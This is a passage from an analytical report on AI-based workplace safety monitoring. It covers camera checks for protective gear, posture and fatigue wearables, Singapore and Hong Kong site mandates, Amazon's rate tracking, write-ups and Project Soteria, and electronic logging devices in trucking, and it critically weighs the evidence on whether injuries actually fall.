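To test this, the three researchers ran the one-pass and three-pass versions on 12 videos of about 30 minutes each, then reviewed every flag and agreed on which were correct. Precision was about 12% higher with three passes. The largest gains were for gloves and eye protection, which are hard to judge from a single frame.

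Sriram and colleagues describe this as an informal check during development. They judged their own system on the same videos they had used to develop it, and they want independent raters and new footage for a proper test. They don't report the precision, so a 12% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 45% or from 80% to 90%. They reviewed only the flags, so they couldn't count violations that both versions missed, and the system's sensitivity is unknown. Poor light caused false alarms, and they had not tested whether the system can track individuals on a crowded site, although its reports list violations by worker.

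The three passes also share a weakness with the three-in-a-row rule. Keeping the two sets of notes apart stops the model from copying its first answer, but the same model writes both from the same footage, so a hood that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. The rules count a violation in the notes as "a clear human observation", although no human has watched the video.

Because the system runs after the shift, it can use larger models than it could run live (the researchers used four high-end graphics cards). But it cannot tell the bricklayer to put her helmet back on while she is working, so its report can make her safer only if a manager acts on it the next day.

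### Posture and fatigue

A missing helmet is easy to see, but much of the harm from physical work builds up slowly in the back, neck and shoulders. A typical posture sensor contains an accelerometer, the component a phone uses to detect which way up it is. The sensor is worn on the back, where it measures how far the wearer leans from vertical and vibrates when the lean passes a set angle. Cameras can estimate the same angle from the positions of the joints. The Maryland system classes a trunk bent more than 48 degrees as awkward and more than 65 degrees as high risk. Sriram and colleagues found such limits hard to set, because a fixed angle does not distinguish picking up a dropped tool from working bent over for an hour.

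Few studies have tested posture sensors on people doing heavy work. *Wearables for Monitoring and Postural Feedback in the Work Context*, a review of research up to March 2023, found 12 studies with 304 workers in total. Eight of the studies covered health professionals and only one covered construction. Most tested prototypes and measured how people moved. Vibration was the most common feedback and the most effective at correcting posture, but better posture during a trial doesn't show that workers will have fewer back injuries over a career.

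Fatigue is harder to measure because no single bodily sign corresponds to it. In *Wearable network for multilevel physical fatigue prediction in manufacturing workers*, Mohapatra, Aravind and colleagues (2024) recorded heart rate, skin temperature and arm and chest movement from 43 people. Each person spent about an hour on each of two tasks copied from factories, laying composite sheets and bundling wires, while wearing weights to tire them faster. Between rounds, participants rated their own fatigue from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a model to predict these ratings from the sensor data.

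The predictions were off by 2.27 points on average, so a worker who would say 5 might show up as 3 or 7. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10, always guessing 5 without the sensors would be off by 2.5 on average. The real ratings were not evenly spread, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the sensors add less than one might hope. The researchers made the model treat underestimates as worse than overestimates, which cut the share of predictions that were too low from 71% to 38%. That is sensible if the aim is to protect workers, but it means the designers made a safety decision for everyone who wears the device.

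The model also performed about 21% better on people whose data had helped to train it than on new people. Most participants were university students, the average age of participants was 25, and only four were 29 or older. A high peak heart rate was one of the model's strongest signals of fatigue. Since maximum heart rate declines with age, the model may well underestimate fatigue in a tired 55-year-old, who needs an accurate reading more than a student does.

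Training the model on each new worker would help, but it depends on workers rating their fatigue honestly. When Mohapatra and colleagues used the system in two factories, some participants were reluctant to report high fatigue, possibly because management might notice. A model trained on such ratings would learn to classify tired workers as rested. The researchers also lost a quarter of the factory data because of sweat and loose sensors.

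Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, conclude that researchers still test posture and fatigue sensing mostly under controlled conditions. Their survey itself presents a laboratory result as a factory result by describing the 43 participants as workers in a real manufacturing environment. Urrea (2026), in *Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing Using Wearable Sensor Fusion*, reports 89.3% accuracy in sorting simulated workers into three levels of fatigue. Muscle sensors added 7 percentage points of accuracy, and three facts about the work situation that need no sensor added 5.

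### Where cameras are compulsory

Since 1 June 2024, Singapore has required video surveillance on construction sites with a contract value of S$5 million or more. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *FAQs for video surveillance system (VSS) for construction worksites* (2024), cameras must cover places where someone could fall more than two metres, scaffolding work, excavations, lifting operations, loading areas, and confined spaces where cameras can be installed safely. Contractors must keep footage for at least 30 days, or 180 days after a serious incident.

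Singapore's law requires cameras but not software to analyse the footage. The ministry encourages automatic analysis, and small and medium-sized firms can get a grant for a camera system only if it includes AI. A contractor can comply by recording everything and reviewing it now and then, in which case people still make all the safety decisions.

The Hong Kong government has required a package of digital safety tools on its own works contracts above HK$30 million since February 2023, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Smart Site Safety System*. The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers' *Practical Approaches to Smart Site Safety System (4S) Adoption* reports that selected parts of the package became mandatory in July 2024 for other building projects above the same value. The government acted first as a client, which is quicker than legislating, and then as a regulator.

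### Do injuries fall?

RTHK's *Hong Kong to enforce smart safety systems on sites* (2026) quotes Bernadette Linn, Hong Kong's development secretary, as saying that accident rates fell by roughly 20% between 2023 and 2025, largely because of the smart site system. The Development Bureau figures for public works in the table allow a rough check. They count deaths and injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days.

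| Year | Accidents | Million hours worked | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 209 | 108.5 | 1.93 |
| 2022 | 198 | 125.7 | 1.57 |
| 2023 | 239 | 132.6 | 1.80 |
| 2024 | 237 | 146.2 | 1.62 |
| 2025 | 189 | 141.8 | 1.33 |

The rate on public works fell 26% from 2023 to 2025, too much to be due to chance alone. But it had also fallen 18% from 2021 to 2022, before the requirement existed, and it rose 14% in 2023, the year the requirement began. From 2022 to 2025, it fell 15%. The rise in 2023 isn't strong evidence against the system, because the rule presumably reached sites gradually as new contracts began. However, some improvement was likely after a year as bad as 2023, even without the system. Because there is no comparison with similar sites that lacked the system, the figures can't show how much of the fall it caused.

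Companies that sell the technology report larger effects. *38 Factory Safety Monitoring Trends* (2026), from the camera software maker Voxel, advertises injury reductions of "up to 77%", which describes the best result rather than the usual one. Voxel also reports that recordable injuries fell 21% at Vertical Cold Storage, a warehouse company, after it introduced AI monitoring. That figure covers all the company's facilities, so there is no comparison group without cameras. In Türkiye, an employers' confederation put video analysis from the company Intenseye into 200 firms. The firms reported fewer accidents, according to the ILO, which gives no figure. The ILO also mentions that the software has captured over 15 million unsafe acts and conditions worldwide, but this is a count of flags and doesn't measure harm.

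Among vendor claims, StrongArm Tech's claim about its wearable sensors is backed by the best-designed study. The company says the sensors cut the cost of the injuries they target by 35%, based on an actuarial study of 15 deployments over three years, each with a control group. The strength of this evidence depends on how the company or its customers chose the control groups. If the managers who cared most about safety got the sensors first, their workers might have had fewer injuries even without them.

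There are very few independent evaluations. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched for studies published since 2018 that measured the effect of an AI safety tool on injury, illness or death at work. Their search, last updated in January 2024, found 1,255 articles, of which two qualified. They rated one as low quality and left it out. The other was a trial with 94 engineers and office workers in Japan, in which 48 got daily exercise tips from a chatbot and 46 followed a regular exercise routine. The share with severe neck, shoulder or back symptoms fell from 77% to 33% in the chatbot group and from 76% to 67% in the control group. This result is encouraging for chatbots, but the trial did not test cameras or sensors. Jetha and colleagues thought it premature to recommend widespread use of AI for workplace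 safety.

Fewer flagged events do not necessarily mean fewer injuries. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, a study of hospital patients rather than workers, found 1.02 falls per 1,000 patient-days with AI monitoring and 1.29 without. But six of the 17 falls in the monitored group caused injuries, compared with four of 20 in the other group. These numbers are too small to show whether monitoring affected the likelihood of injury.

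The violations that cameras detect most easily may not be the ones that matter most. Fan and Authried list vehicles and falls from height among the leading causes of fatal accidents, and a helmet does little for someone who falls ten metres. A site could halve its helmet violations without making its scaffolds any safer.

A proper test would have to be large, which partly explains why there are so few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in injuries, researchers would need about 350 injuries in the group without the system. At an injury rate of 4.0, that means following about 120 warehouses with 150 workers each for a year, half of them with the system. No single site can run such a test, but a large vendor or an employers' federation can. If the Turkish confederation had first installed the software in a randomly chosen half of its 200 firms, it could have produced better evidence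 than everything above, at almost no extra cost.

### Other uses for the footage

A camera installed to catch people walking under suspended loads also records who came back late from lunch and who was talking to a union organiser. Under Singapore's guidance, employers should set clear rules on how they use the cameras, keep them out of places like restrooms and limit who can watch the recordings. But the Ministry of Manpower's *Video surveillance system (VSS) for construction sector* lists general surveillance among the reasons for the cameras, along with deterring unsafe behaviour, and sites must by law keep at least a month of footage.

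Vision-language models make it easier to reuse safety footage for other purposes. A conventional detector finds only what its developers trained it to find, so a new purpose requires new training data, whereas a vision-language model requires only a new question. The Maryland system already looks for workers using their phones, and a manager with the same footage could ask it who sat down most often.

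Wearable sensors can also collect health data. *Smart helmets, wristbands for construction workers* (The Star, 2023) reports that one of Hong Kong's public housing providers planned helmets and wristbands that track location, heart rate and blood pressure. The trade unionist Wong Ping argued that their use should be voluntary because workers may not want employers to track their health. An employer who learns from a wristband that a labourer has high blood pressure might move him to lighter work or decline to hire him for the next project.

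Productivity monitoring gives an idea of what workers fear from safety cameras. In Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026), the Australian Workers Union describes a warehouse where second-by-second tracking, including of toilet breaks, reportedly gave some employees panic attacks before they went in. Employers bought that tool to measure output, but a safety camera that identifies individuals could supply much of the same information.

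Designers can limit the reuse of monitoring data by collecting less of it. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* describes a trial in which cameras at a construction site's gate checked entering workers for helmets, chinstraps, goggles and high-visibility clothing. A gate camera misses a worker who takes her helmet off later, but it doesn't record the rest of her day. *MIRO* (Halder, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses radar instead of cameras in stone-cutting yards, partly because of workers' concerns about privacy. Radar captures movement but not faces, and combined with dust sensors it can estimate how much dust each worker is exposed to. In a pilot, grinding produced far more dust than chipping, which can help an employer decide where to install dust extraction. To estimate each person's exposure, though, the system still has to tell workers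 apart and follow them around the yard.

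## Software that sets pace, rest and discipline in warehouses

Warehouse managers can usually track workers through their handheld scanners, without cameras. Pickers, who take ordered goods from the shelves, scan each item to keep the stock count accurate. Each scan also records the time and the picker's login, so managers can see how fast each picker works and when they stop.

Amazon is the best-documented example. In 2023 it had more than 1,000 US warehouses, where over 740,000 people worked. Much of what outsiders know about its system comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained internal Amazon studies that had come to light in a legal case in Washington State. Amazon disputes the report's conclusions. The internal studies deserve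 more weight than the interviews, since people with bad experiences are more likely to come forward. But Amazon handed over only part of its research, and the rest might lead to different conclusions.

### From a scan to a warning

Amazon's software computes several measures from the scans. The rate is the number of items a worker handles per hour, and takt time is the average number of seconds between scans. Unknown idle time is time with no recorded activity and no valid reason. A picker who handles 2,400 items in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks has a rate of 267 items per hour and a takt time of 13.5 seconds.

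One worker told the Senate staff that he had to average 13 seconds or less per scan, and that stretching, machine faults and trips to the toilet all counted against the average. After a ten-minute trip, he would have to scan an item every 10.8 seconds for the other 50 minutes of the hour to catch up.

Workers at robotic warehouses, where machines bring the shelves to them, reported targets of up to 350 items an hour for stowing (putting goods into storage) and up to 450 for picking. Those who seal small envelopes reported 600, or one every six seconds. Because the robots remove the walking, workers have more time for reaching and turning. Carrier Management (2020), drawing on an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported about 100 items an hour for traditional warehouses and up to 400 for robotic ones.

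Managers also rank workers against each other. A message on one packer's screen showed that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour since six that morning and ranked 8th out of 63 people. Many workstations run games in which players advance by working faster. In a public reply to the Senate report, Amazon called the games voluntary and denied that they are meant to speed people up. But according to an internal checklist that a low-level manager showed the Senate staff, the games raised productivity by 20% over time.

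Amazon uses speed rankings to discipline warehouse workers. Its lawyers told the committee that the system compares entry-level workers each week with others doing the same job at the same site, excluding anyone with under 160 hours at the company or under five hours in that job that week. The slowest 5% may get a write-up, a formal warning on their record that the software generates automatically. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this rarely happens. In 2020, a write-up also required the worker's rate to be below half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

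Amazon denies that it has quotas. It argues that its expectations reflect what the team at a site achieves in a given week, so it asks only for what the vast majority already do. That protects workers from a target nobody can reach, but some workers will always rank slowest. Among 200 pickers, ten make up the slowest 5% whether the team averages 200 items an hour or 300, and if everyone speeds up to stay out of the bottom ten, the next expectation rises too. The half-rate condition would blunt this effect, because a picker can be among the slowest ten while working well above half the expected rate.

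Managers have more say over idle time. In December 2023, the system recorded 48 minutes of it for a worker in Washington State, who explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and he received a written warning for the other 34. The manager decided which minutes to excuse, but the software had already picked out the minutes that had to be explained. Some warnings reached workers more than ten days after the idle time, when few people can remember what they were doing at a given minute. One worker told the Senate staff that she timed her day on her watch in case she had to defend herself.

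### Why the pace is a safety decision

Managers treat the rate as a measure of productivity, but it also measures exposure to a hazard, as decibels and milligrams of dust do. The risk of musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, tendons, joints and nerves) depends on posture, force, the number of repetitions and how long they go on, and the rate sets the number of repetitions. A chart in Amazon's own ergonomics procedure rates the risk by how often a movement recurs and how much of the shift it fills. When both are high, the chart classes these disorders as "very likely".

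Software that sets a required rate of 300 picks an hour instead of 200 makes a delegated safety decision, even if the employer doesn't call it one. It also discourages rest, because every pause lowers a worker's rate and may count as idle time. The software affects how carefully people work, too. Workers told Senate staff that they skipped ladders or lifted heavy boxes alone because the safe method took too long.

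The label affects who sets the pick rate and what they have to consider. A manager would normally have to assess the risk before bringing a new solvent into a warehouse, but may have to look only at last week's output before raising the rate by ten picks an hour.

### Project Soteria

In spring 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the total injury rate at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below its 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed over 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers across 28 weeks and tested 42 variables, including the weight people lifted, the number of items they handled, customer demand, staffing, write-ups and earlier injuries.

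Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March, paused automatic write-ups for speed two weeks later, and around the same time allowed unlimited unpaid time off until 1 May. The Soteria team concluded that the pause in write-ups helped reduce injuries. It also found that injuries rose with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker processed per hour and the total weight lifted.

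At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed and more than doubled after a second write-up or a final warning. The team attributed this to stress and fear of dismissal. During the pause in write-ups for speed, managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety, which makes it harder to tell what the pause achieved.

The team also studied flexible time, the paid or unpaid hours that workers can take off when they need to. For an average full-time worker, each additional 15 hours was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury. Amazon seems to have been considering cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26, which the team predicted would raise reported injuries by 25%. The first estimate implies a smaller increase of about 16% for a 14-hour cut.

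Both estimates cover only reported injuries. Rest probably does help a sore wrist, but a worker with hours to spare can also recover at home without telling anyone, which looks the same in the data as no injury.

The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep write-ups paused while it continued its research and to test more flexible time at a few sites. The leaders refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted measures that would not hurt productivity or on-time delivery. The team then proposed writing up the slowest 3% instead of the slowest 5%, which for 200 pickers means six people a week instead of ten. Amazon used the 3% threshold when it restarted write-ups in October 2020 but later went back to 5%.

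### From fewer injuries to more speed

After the refusal, the Soteria team worked on a different problem, which it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". A little notation makes the change clear. Let I(r, x) be the likelihood of injury when people work at rate r under a set of policies x, such as time off, staffing and discipline. The original task was:

choose x to make I(r, x) as small as possible

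The new task was:

choose r and x to make r as large as possible, while I(r, x) stays at or below a fixed level I₀

If a policy of extra rest cuts injuries by 15%, workers keep that reduction under the original task. Under the new task, the same policy allows a higher work rate, which rises until injuries return to I₀, so workers get the extra rest but no reduction in injuries.

The team calculated that pickers at robotic warehouses could go from 282 to 341 items an hour, or 21% faster, without more injuries. To do this, Amazon would have had to make seven other changes, including raising unpaid time off by more than 600%, filling every position and issuing far more write-ups.

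The recommendation to issue more write-ups is odd, because the same report linked write-ups to a higher risk of injury. It may show how a model fitted to past records can mislead when it is used to choose new policies. If sites that issued many write-ups were safer for some other reason, the model would treat write-ups as protective. The Senate staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

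Every employer accepts some level of injury, since no warehouse can operate without risk. The important questions are how an employer chooses that level, I₀, and who has a say in it. Keeping injuries constant preserves the company's existing level, which at Amazon was well above the industry average.

A later trial suggests that the trade-off may be milder than the leaders feared. Between April and June 2021, pickers at a warehouse in Washington State spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Their musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above its pre-trial level. The 50% figure is rough because a single site has few injuries in three months. Amazon has said publicly that it rotates jobs at some sites, but the Senate staff could not establish whether the trial led to this.

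### The review that rejected Soteria

In 2022 the Soteria team again linked pace to injuries at robotic warehouses. It proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought a worker the next shelf. Amazon's head of workplace health and safety had a second team, Core AI, re-examine the data. Its economists, engineers and applied scientists studied records from May 2020 to March 2022.

Core AI found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injuries. Faster workers got hurt less, and those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers have a higher "frailty", an underlying tendency to get hurt, which also makes them slower. It advised against trying the gap between shelves, and Amazon dropped the idea. Amazon instead tested holding safety meetings for new workers every two weeks rather than every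 four, and concluded that this reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

Amazon calls Soteria outdated and inaccurate and says it never used the work, but its 3% threshold in October 2020 matched what the team had proposed in August. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified in the Washington case that Soteria had not properly controlled for other factors and that the pause in write-ups had not caused the fall in injuries.

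Some of this criticism is right. Several policies changed almost at once in March 2020, and the pandemic changed much else, including who came to work. The doubling of risk after a write-up is also weaker evidence than it looks, because write-ups go to the slowest workers, and by Core AI's figures slow workers get hurt about twice as often as fast ones. People with write-ups would therefore have roughly double the risk even if the write-ups did no harm. Comparing each worker before and after a write-up removes lasting differences between people, but it doesn't account for temporary changes. For example, a worker whose back starts to ache in May might slow down, get a write-up in June and report the injury in July.

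Core AI's own result has the same flaw in the opposite direction. The team could not follow individuals over time and compared speed with injuries on the same day. A picker who gets hurt at noon will scan fewer items by evening. Core AI acknowledged this limitation. It also had no data on the rates Amazon expected people to reach, so it could not test whether a demanding target makes people rush.

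Comparing the injury rates of fast and slow workers, however accurately, doesn't show whether the robots' pace causes injuries. Suppose sturdy pickers handle 250 items an hour and have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, while pickers with bad backs handle 100 items and have 8 injuries. Suppose also that working a fifth faster raises anyone's risk by a quarter. If everyone speeds up by that much, the sturdy pickers go to 300 items and 5 injuries, and the others to 120 items and 10 injuries. The faster group still has half the injury rate of the slower one, even though the extra speed raised everyone's risk. Core AI's finding that fast workers are safer could therefore be true even if slower robots would make all workers safer.

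Amazon could have settled this with a trial, by putting the gap between shelves into a randomly chosen half of its robotic warehouses and counting injuries for a year. Its changes to the write-up threshold allow an easier test for write-ups. Workers in the slowest 5% but not the slowest 3% were exempt from write-ups while the lower threshold applied, and became liable again afterwards. Comparing their injuries with those of workers just faster than the slowest 5%, before and after each change, would show fairly well whether write-ups do harm. Johnson and colleagues used a similar comparison around OSHA's cut-offs.

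A third internal team, in Amazon's Business Intelligence group, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses for small goods, but a weak one or none at several other types of warehouse. It apparently did not adjust for factors such as how long people had been in the job. Together with what ergonomists know about repetition, the evidence makes it likely that pace adds to strain injuries at robotic sites, though how much is unclear.

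### A limit that software would have enforced

Around 2021 another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, tried to determine how many picks a worker's lower back can tolerate. It studied pickers at robotic warehouses, who turn between a shelf and a bin thousands of times a shift. The team calculated an upper limit of 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour over nine hours of actual work. The average picker made 2,398, and at some sites pickers made over 3,000.

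The team proposed that software enforce the limit. Amazon already had a program called Mind & Body Moments, which shows a 30-second on-screen prompt every hour suggesting stretching or breathing exercises. Under the proposal, the software would track each picker's pace and, if she was on course to pass 1,940, stop assigning work until she had taken a break. This delegated safety decision protects the worker. A picker who chooses to rest loses ground in the ranking and may have to explain herself, but nobody can blame her for a break the system imposed.

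The breaks would have had to be much longer than 30 seconds. At the average pace, a picker reaches 1,940 movements after about 7 hours and 17 minutes, so the software would have needed to impose about 103 minutes of rest per shift, or more than 11 minutes an hour. Slowing the work from one pick every 13.5 seconds to one every 16.7 would also keep the total to 1,940.

The limit's likely benefit is uncertain. The team estimated that it would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. This equals the share of movements the limit would remove (458 of 2,398), so the team probably assumed that risk falls in proportion to movements. The team also estimated that every 100 extra items per shift raise the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If that is a relative increase, removing 458 items would cut the risk by only 3% to 4%.

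Amazon tried the breaks only in what the team called a "pre-pilot", meant to reveal any disruption to operations. The team had warned that it would be too small to measure an effect on injuries. Amazon says the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective. Its lawyers cited testimony that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. The failure they describe is in the software and reveals little about whether fewer movements would prevent injuries, which Amazon could have tested by lowering its expected rates. Amazon kept the 30-second prompts, which it had approved for more than 450 sites, although the Elderwand team wrote that the prompts had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal injuries.

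Amazon did adopt another protective use of software. Its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height, where reaching puts less strain on the body. According to Amazon, this cut the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. These figures measure force, so the effect on injuries may be larger or smaller. The change also doesn't slow workers down, which probably made it easier to accept than Elderwand's limit. But a modest increase in pace, from 282 to 297 items an hour, would cancel the 5% reduction for the lower back.

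### The Washington case

Regulators in Washington State tried to treat the pace of work as a hazard under the law. In 2021 and 2022 they issued four citations covering three Amazon warehouses, alleging that repetitive movements at high speed put workers at risk of injury. The Washington Department of Labor and Industries (2022) set a penalty of $60,000 for the warehouse in Kent. Amazon appealed, and Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals heard the case in 2023. The Columbian reported that the department cited Amazon again, over a warehouse in Spokane, during the hearing.

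In July 2024, Pfeifer vacated all four citations. He ruled that Amazon had a robust safety program and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). Amazon told Insurance Journal (2024) that the judge had found too little evidence that the pace of work was hazardous. In October 2024 the board declined to review the ruling, which is what Amazon means when it says the decision held up on appeal. The department disagreed with the judge on the facts and the law and said it would go to the superior court, which can retry the case on the same record.

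The ruling carries weight because the judge heard weeks of testimony from workers, ergonomists and other experts, including criticism of Soteria, and both sides could challenge the witnesses. The Senate staff's interviews were not open to challenge in this way. But the judge had to decide whether the state had proved its case against particular jobs at particular sites, and a company-wide injury rate, however high, can't show which jobs cause the injuries. Amazon also controls the best data and is the only party that can run the experiments, so a regulator can fail to prove a hazard that exists.

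The federal cases began in 2022, when OSHA opened investigations at ten Amazon sites. It recommended fewer repetitions and more breaks at several of them. In December 2024 it dropped nine of ten citations in a settlement, as Rosenblatt reported in *Amazon, OSHA reach settlement over warehouse safety citations*. Amazon accepted the remaining one, for a site in Illinois, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Boost Worker Safety Nationwide to Settle OSHA Cases*, and said that under the agreement it would continue its existing policies. The US Department of Labor presented the same agreement as a corporate-wide ergonomics program. According to GeekWire, its terms include a $145,000 penalty, two meetings a year to review injury data and a procedure for settling workers' ergonomic complaints.

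By the end of 2024, four US states required warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas, and union members at a New York warehouse have since won a state investigation, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

### Robots and two kinds of injury

The most useful outside evidence on pace comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), which compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. It covered more than 140 US sites from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The study counted an injury as severe if it made the worker miss days of work, as a broken bone or a bad fall often does. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that led to lighter duties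 or a change of job but no absence.

Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries probably fell because robots take over heavy lifting and long walks. The researchers linked the rise in non-severe injuries to the work left for people, which is less varied and much faster, and concluded that pace explained at least part of the rise.

*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), from Greenwood's university, George Mason, adds two pieces of support. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply in periods of high demand, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when the number of orders changes but the building and robots stay the same. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" but reported expected pick rates that were, in some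 cases, two to three times those at other sites. Some described burnout or said that they "zone out".

Amazon chose which warehouses would get robots, so those sites may differ from the others in age, size, staff turnover or other ways. The peaks make it harder to attribute the whole result to such differences, because a building's age, for example, is the same during a sale as before it. Still, the 40% and 77% figures are associations, and robots may not account for all of either.

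Whether robots lower the total number of injuries depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe ones. If a warehouse with 3 severe and 3 non-severe injuries per 100 workers added robots, the rates would change to 1.8 and 5.3, raising the total from 6 to 7.1. The total falls only if severe injuries were almost twice as common as non-severe ones to begin with. An evaluation that counts only injuries with days away from work, as the OSHA inspection study did, would make robots look like a clear success.

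### Amazon's injury rates

The table gives the injury rate at Amazon's US warehouses, which the Senate HELP Committee calculated from Amazon's reports to OSHA. It also gives the government's average for warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, the comparison Amazon prefers.

| Year | Amazon | Large US warehouses | Amazon higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 | 55% |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 | 20% |
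| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 | 14% |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 | 3% |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 | 21% |

The average injury rate for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8 in 2023, and Amazon's was 36% higher. Amazon defends comparing itself with large warehouses by pointing out that the Amazon buildings included have 1,400 employees on average. Large warehouses do have more injuries, but Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so it is largely comparing itself with itself. The fairest comparison would be with the 87 large warehouses that other companies ran in 2023.

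Amazon's injury rate fell by more than a quarter from 2019 to 2023, but by only about 10% from 2017 to 2023, because the 2019 rate was 24% above that of 2017. The committee also suspects that Amazon's in-house first-aid clinics keep some injuries off the record by delaying visits to outside doctors. Amazon rejects this and says that OSHA found only small clerical errors in its records.

Amazon also argues that speed can't be the cause of injuries, because its deliveries got faster while injuries fell. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting steps out of the process, which may not change how fast pickers work. The yearly injury rates don't confirm Soteria's findings either. The rate rose 16% in 2021, after the write-ups resumed, which is consistent with write-ups causing injuries. But by 2023 it was back at its 2020 level with the write-ups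 still in force, so something else must have been bringing it down.

Amazon reports that injuries with at least one missed day fell by 75% from 2019 to 2023, while all recordable injuries fell by only 28%. If injuries with missed days made up more than about 37% of the total in 2019, the rate of all the others must have risen. A rise would fit what Burtch and colleagues found at robotic sites. It could also simply mean that Amazon was giving light duties to more of its injured workers, so that they never missed a day.

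## Monitoring and scoring of commercial drivers

Most American long-distance truck drivers work under a time limit that electronic logging devices (ELDs) help enforce. An ELD connects to a truck's engine and records when the truck is moving, so inspectors can check how long the driver has been working. ELDs are one of the few cases in which researchers have measured how people behave when a device closely monitors one kind of risk and no others.

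### A clock that can't tell who is tired

Federal rules have limited truck drivers' hours since the 1930s. Today a driver may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, and must then take 10 hours off. Drivers used to keep paper logbooks, which critics called "comic books" because they were so easy to falsify (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). In 2012 Congress ordered a switch to electronic records. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2017, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking firms, began enforcing it strictly on 1 April 2018.

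FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes a load of eggs that Lisa and Lee Schmitt hauled from Minnesota to Iowa. They came on duty at 9 a.m., but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m. Their 14-hour duty limit still ran out at 11 p.m. They reached Cedar Rapids at 8:30 p.m. If traffic had left them half an hour away at 11 p.m., they would have had to park until 9 a.m., when the delivery was due, and arrive 30 minutes late.

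With a paper log, drivers could have driven the last half hour and written down something else. Lee Schmitt admits that drivers used to go over the limit, but says that 99% of them would go to bed when they were tired.

An electronic logging device (ELD) doesn't physically stop the truck, but in practice it determines when drivers stop, because any overrun it records can lead to a fine and a mark on the driver's safety record. However, it measures time, which is only a rough guide to fatigue. A rested driver who has reached the limit has to stop even if safe parking is half an hour away, while an exhausted driver with five hours left may continue.

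The ELD record can also weaken a driver's case for stopping early. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, interviewed truckers for her book *Data Driven*. According to *'Data Driven' Review* (Levinson, 2023), Levy observed that a distant dispatcher looking at ELD data and a weather forecast may order a driver onto the road when the driver thinks the weather is too rough.

### The forecast and the result

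In 2015 the US Department of Transportation estimated that the electronic logging mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. A federal study cited in the rulemaking had found that fatigue was a factor in truck accidents that killed an average of 85 people a year, so the department was assuming that better records would prevent nearly a third as many deaths.

The forecast reduction of 562 injuries was half a percent of the total for 2014, when crashes involving large trucks injured about 111,000 people. National crash statistics therefore can't show whether the ELD worked. FreightWaves reports that the rate of fatal truck crashes per mile rose 5.4% from 2016 to 2020, and a reduction as small as the forecast one would be too small to detect within a change of that size.

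*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined the effect of the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate on small trucking firms, or carriers, where it should have been largest. Many large carriers had installed ELDs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. It changed a great deal for small carriers, above all for owner-operators, who drive their own single truck. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. It compared the change among small carriers with the change among a control group of eight large carriers, assuming that anything else that happened in 2018 would have affected both groups alike.

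Drivers did follow the hours rules more closely after the mandate. A University of Arkansas summary of the study reports a 43% fall in hours violations among single-truck carriers. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article by the three researchers in the trade magazine MH&L, gives some of the raw figures. Inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0% during the months of light enforcement and 6.0% once strict enforcement began.

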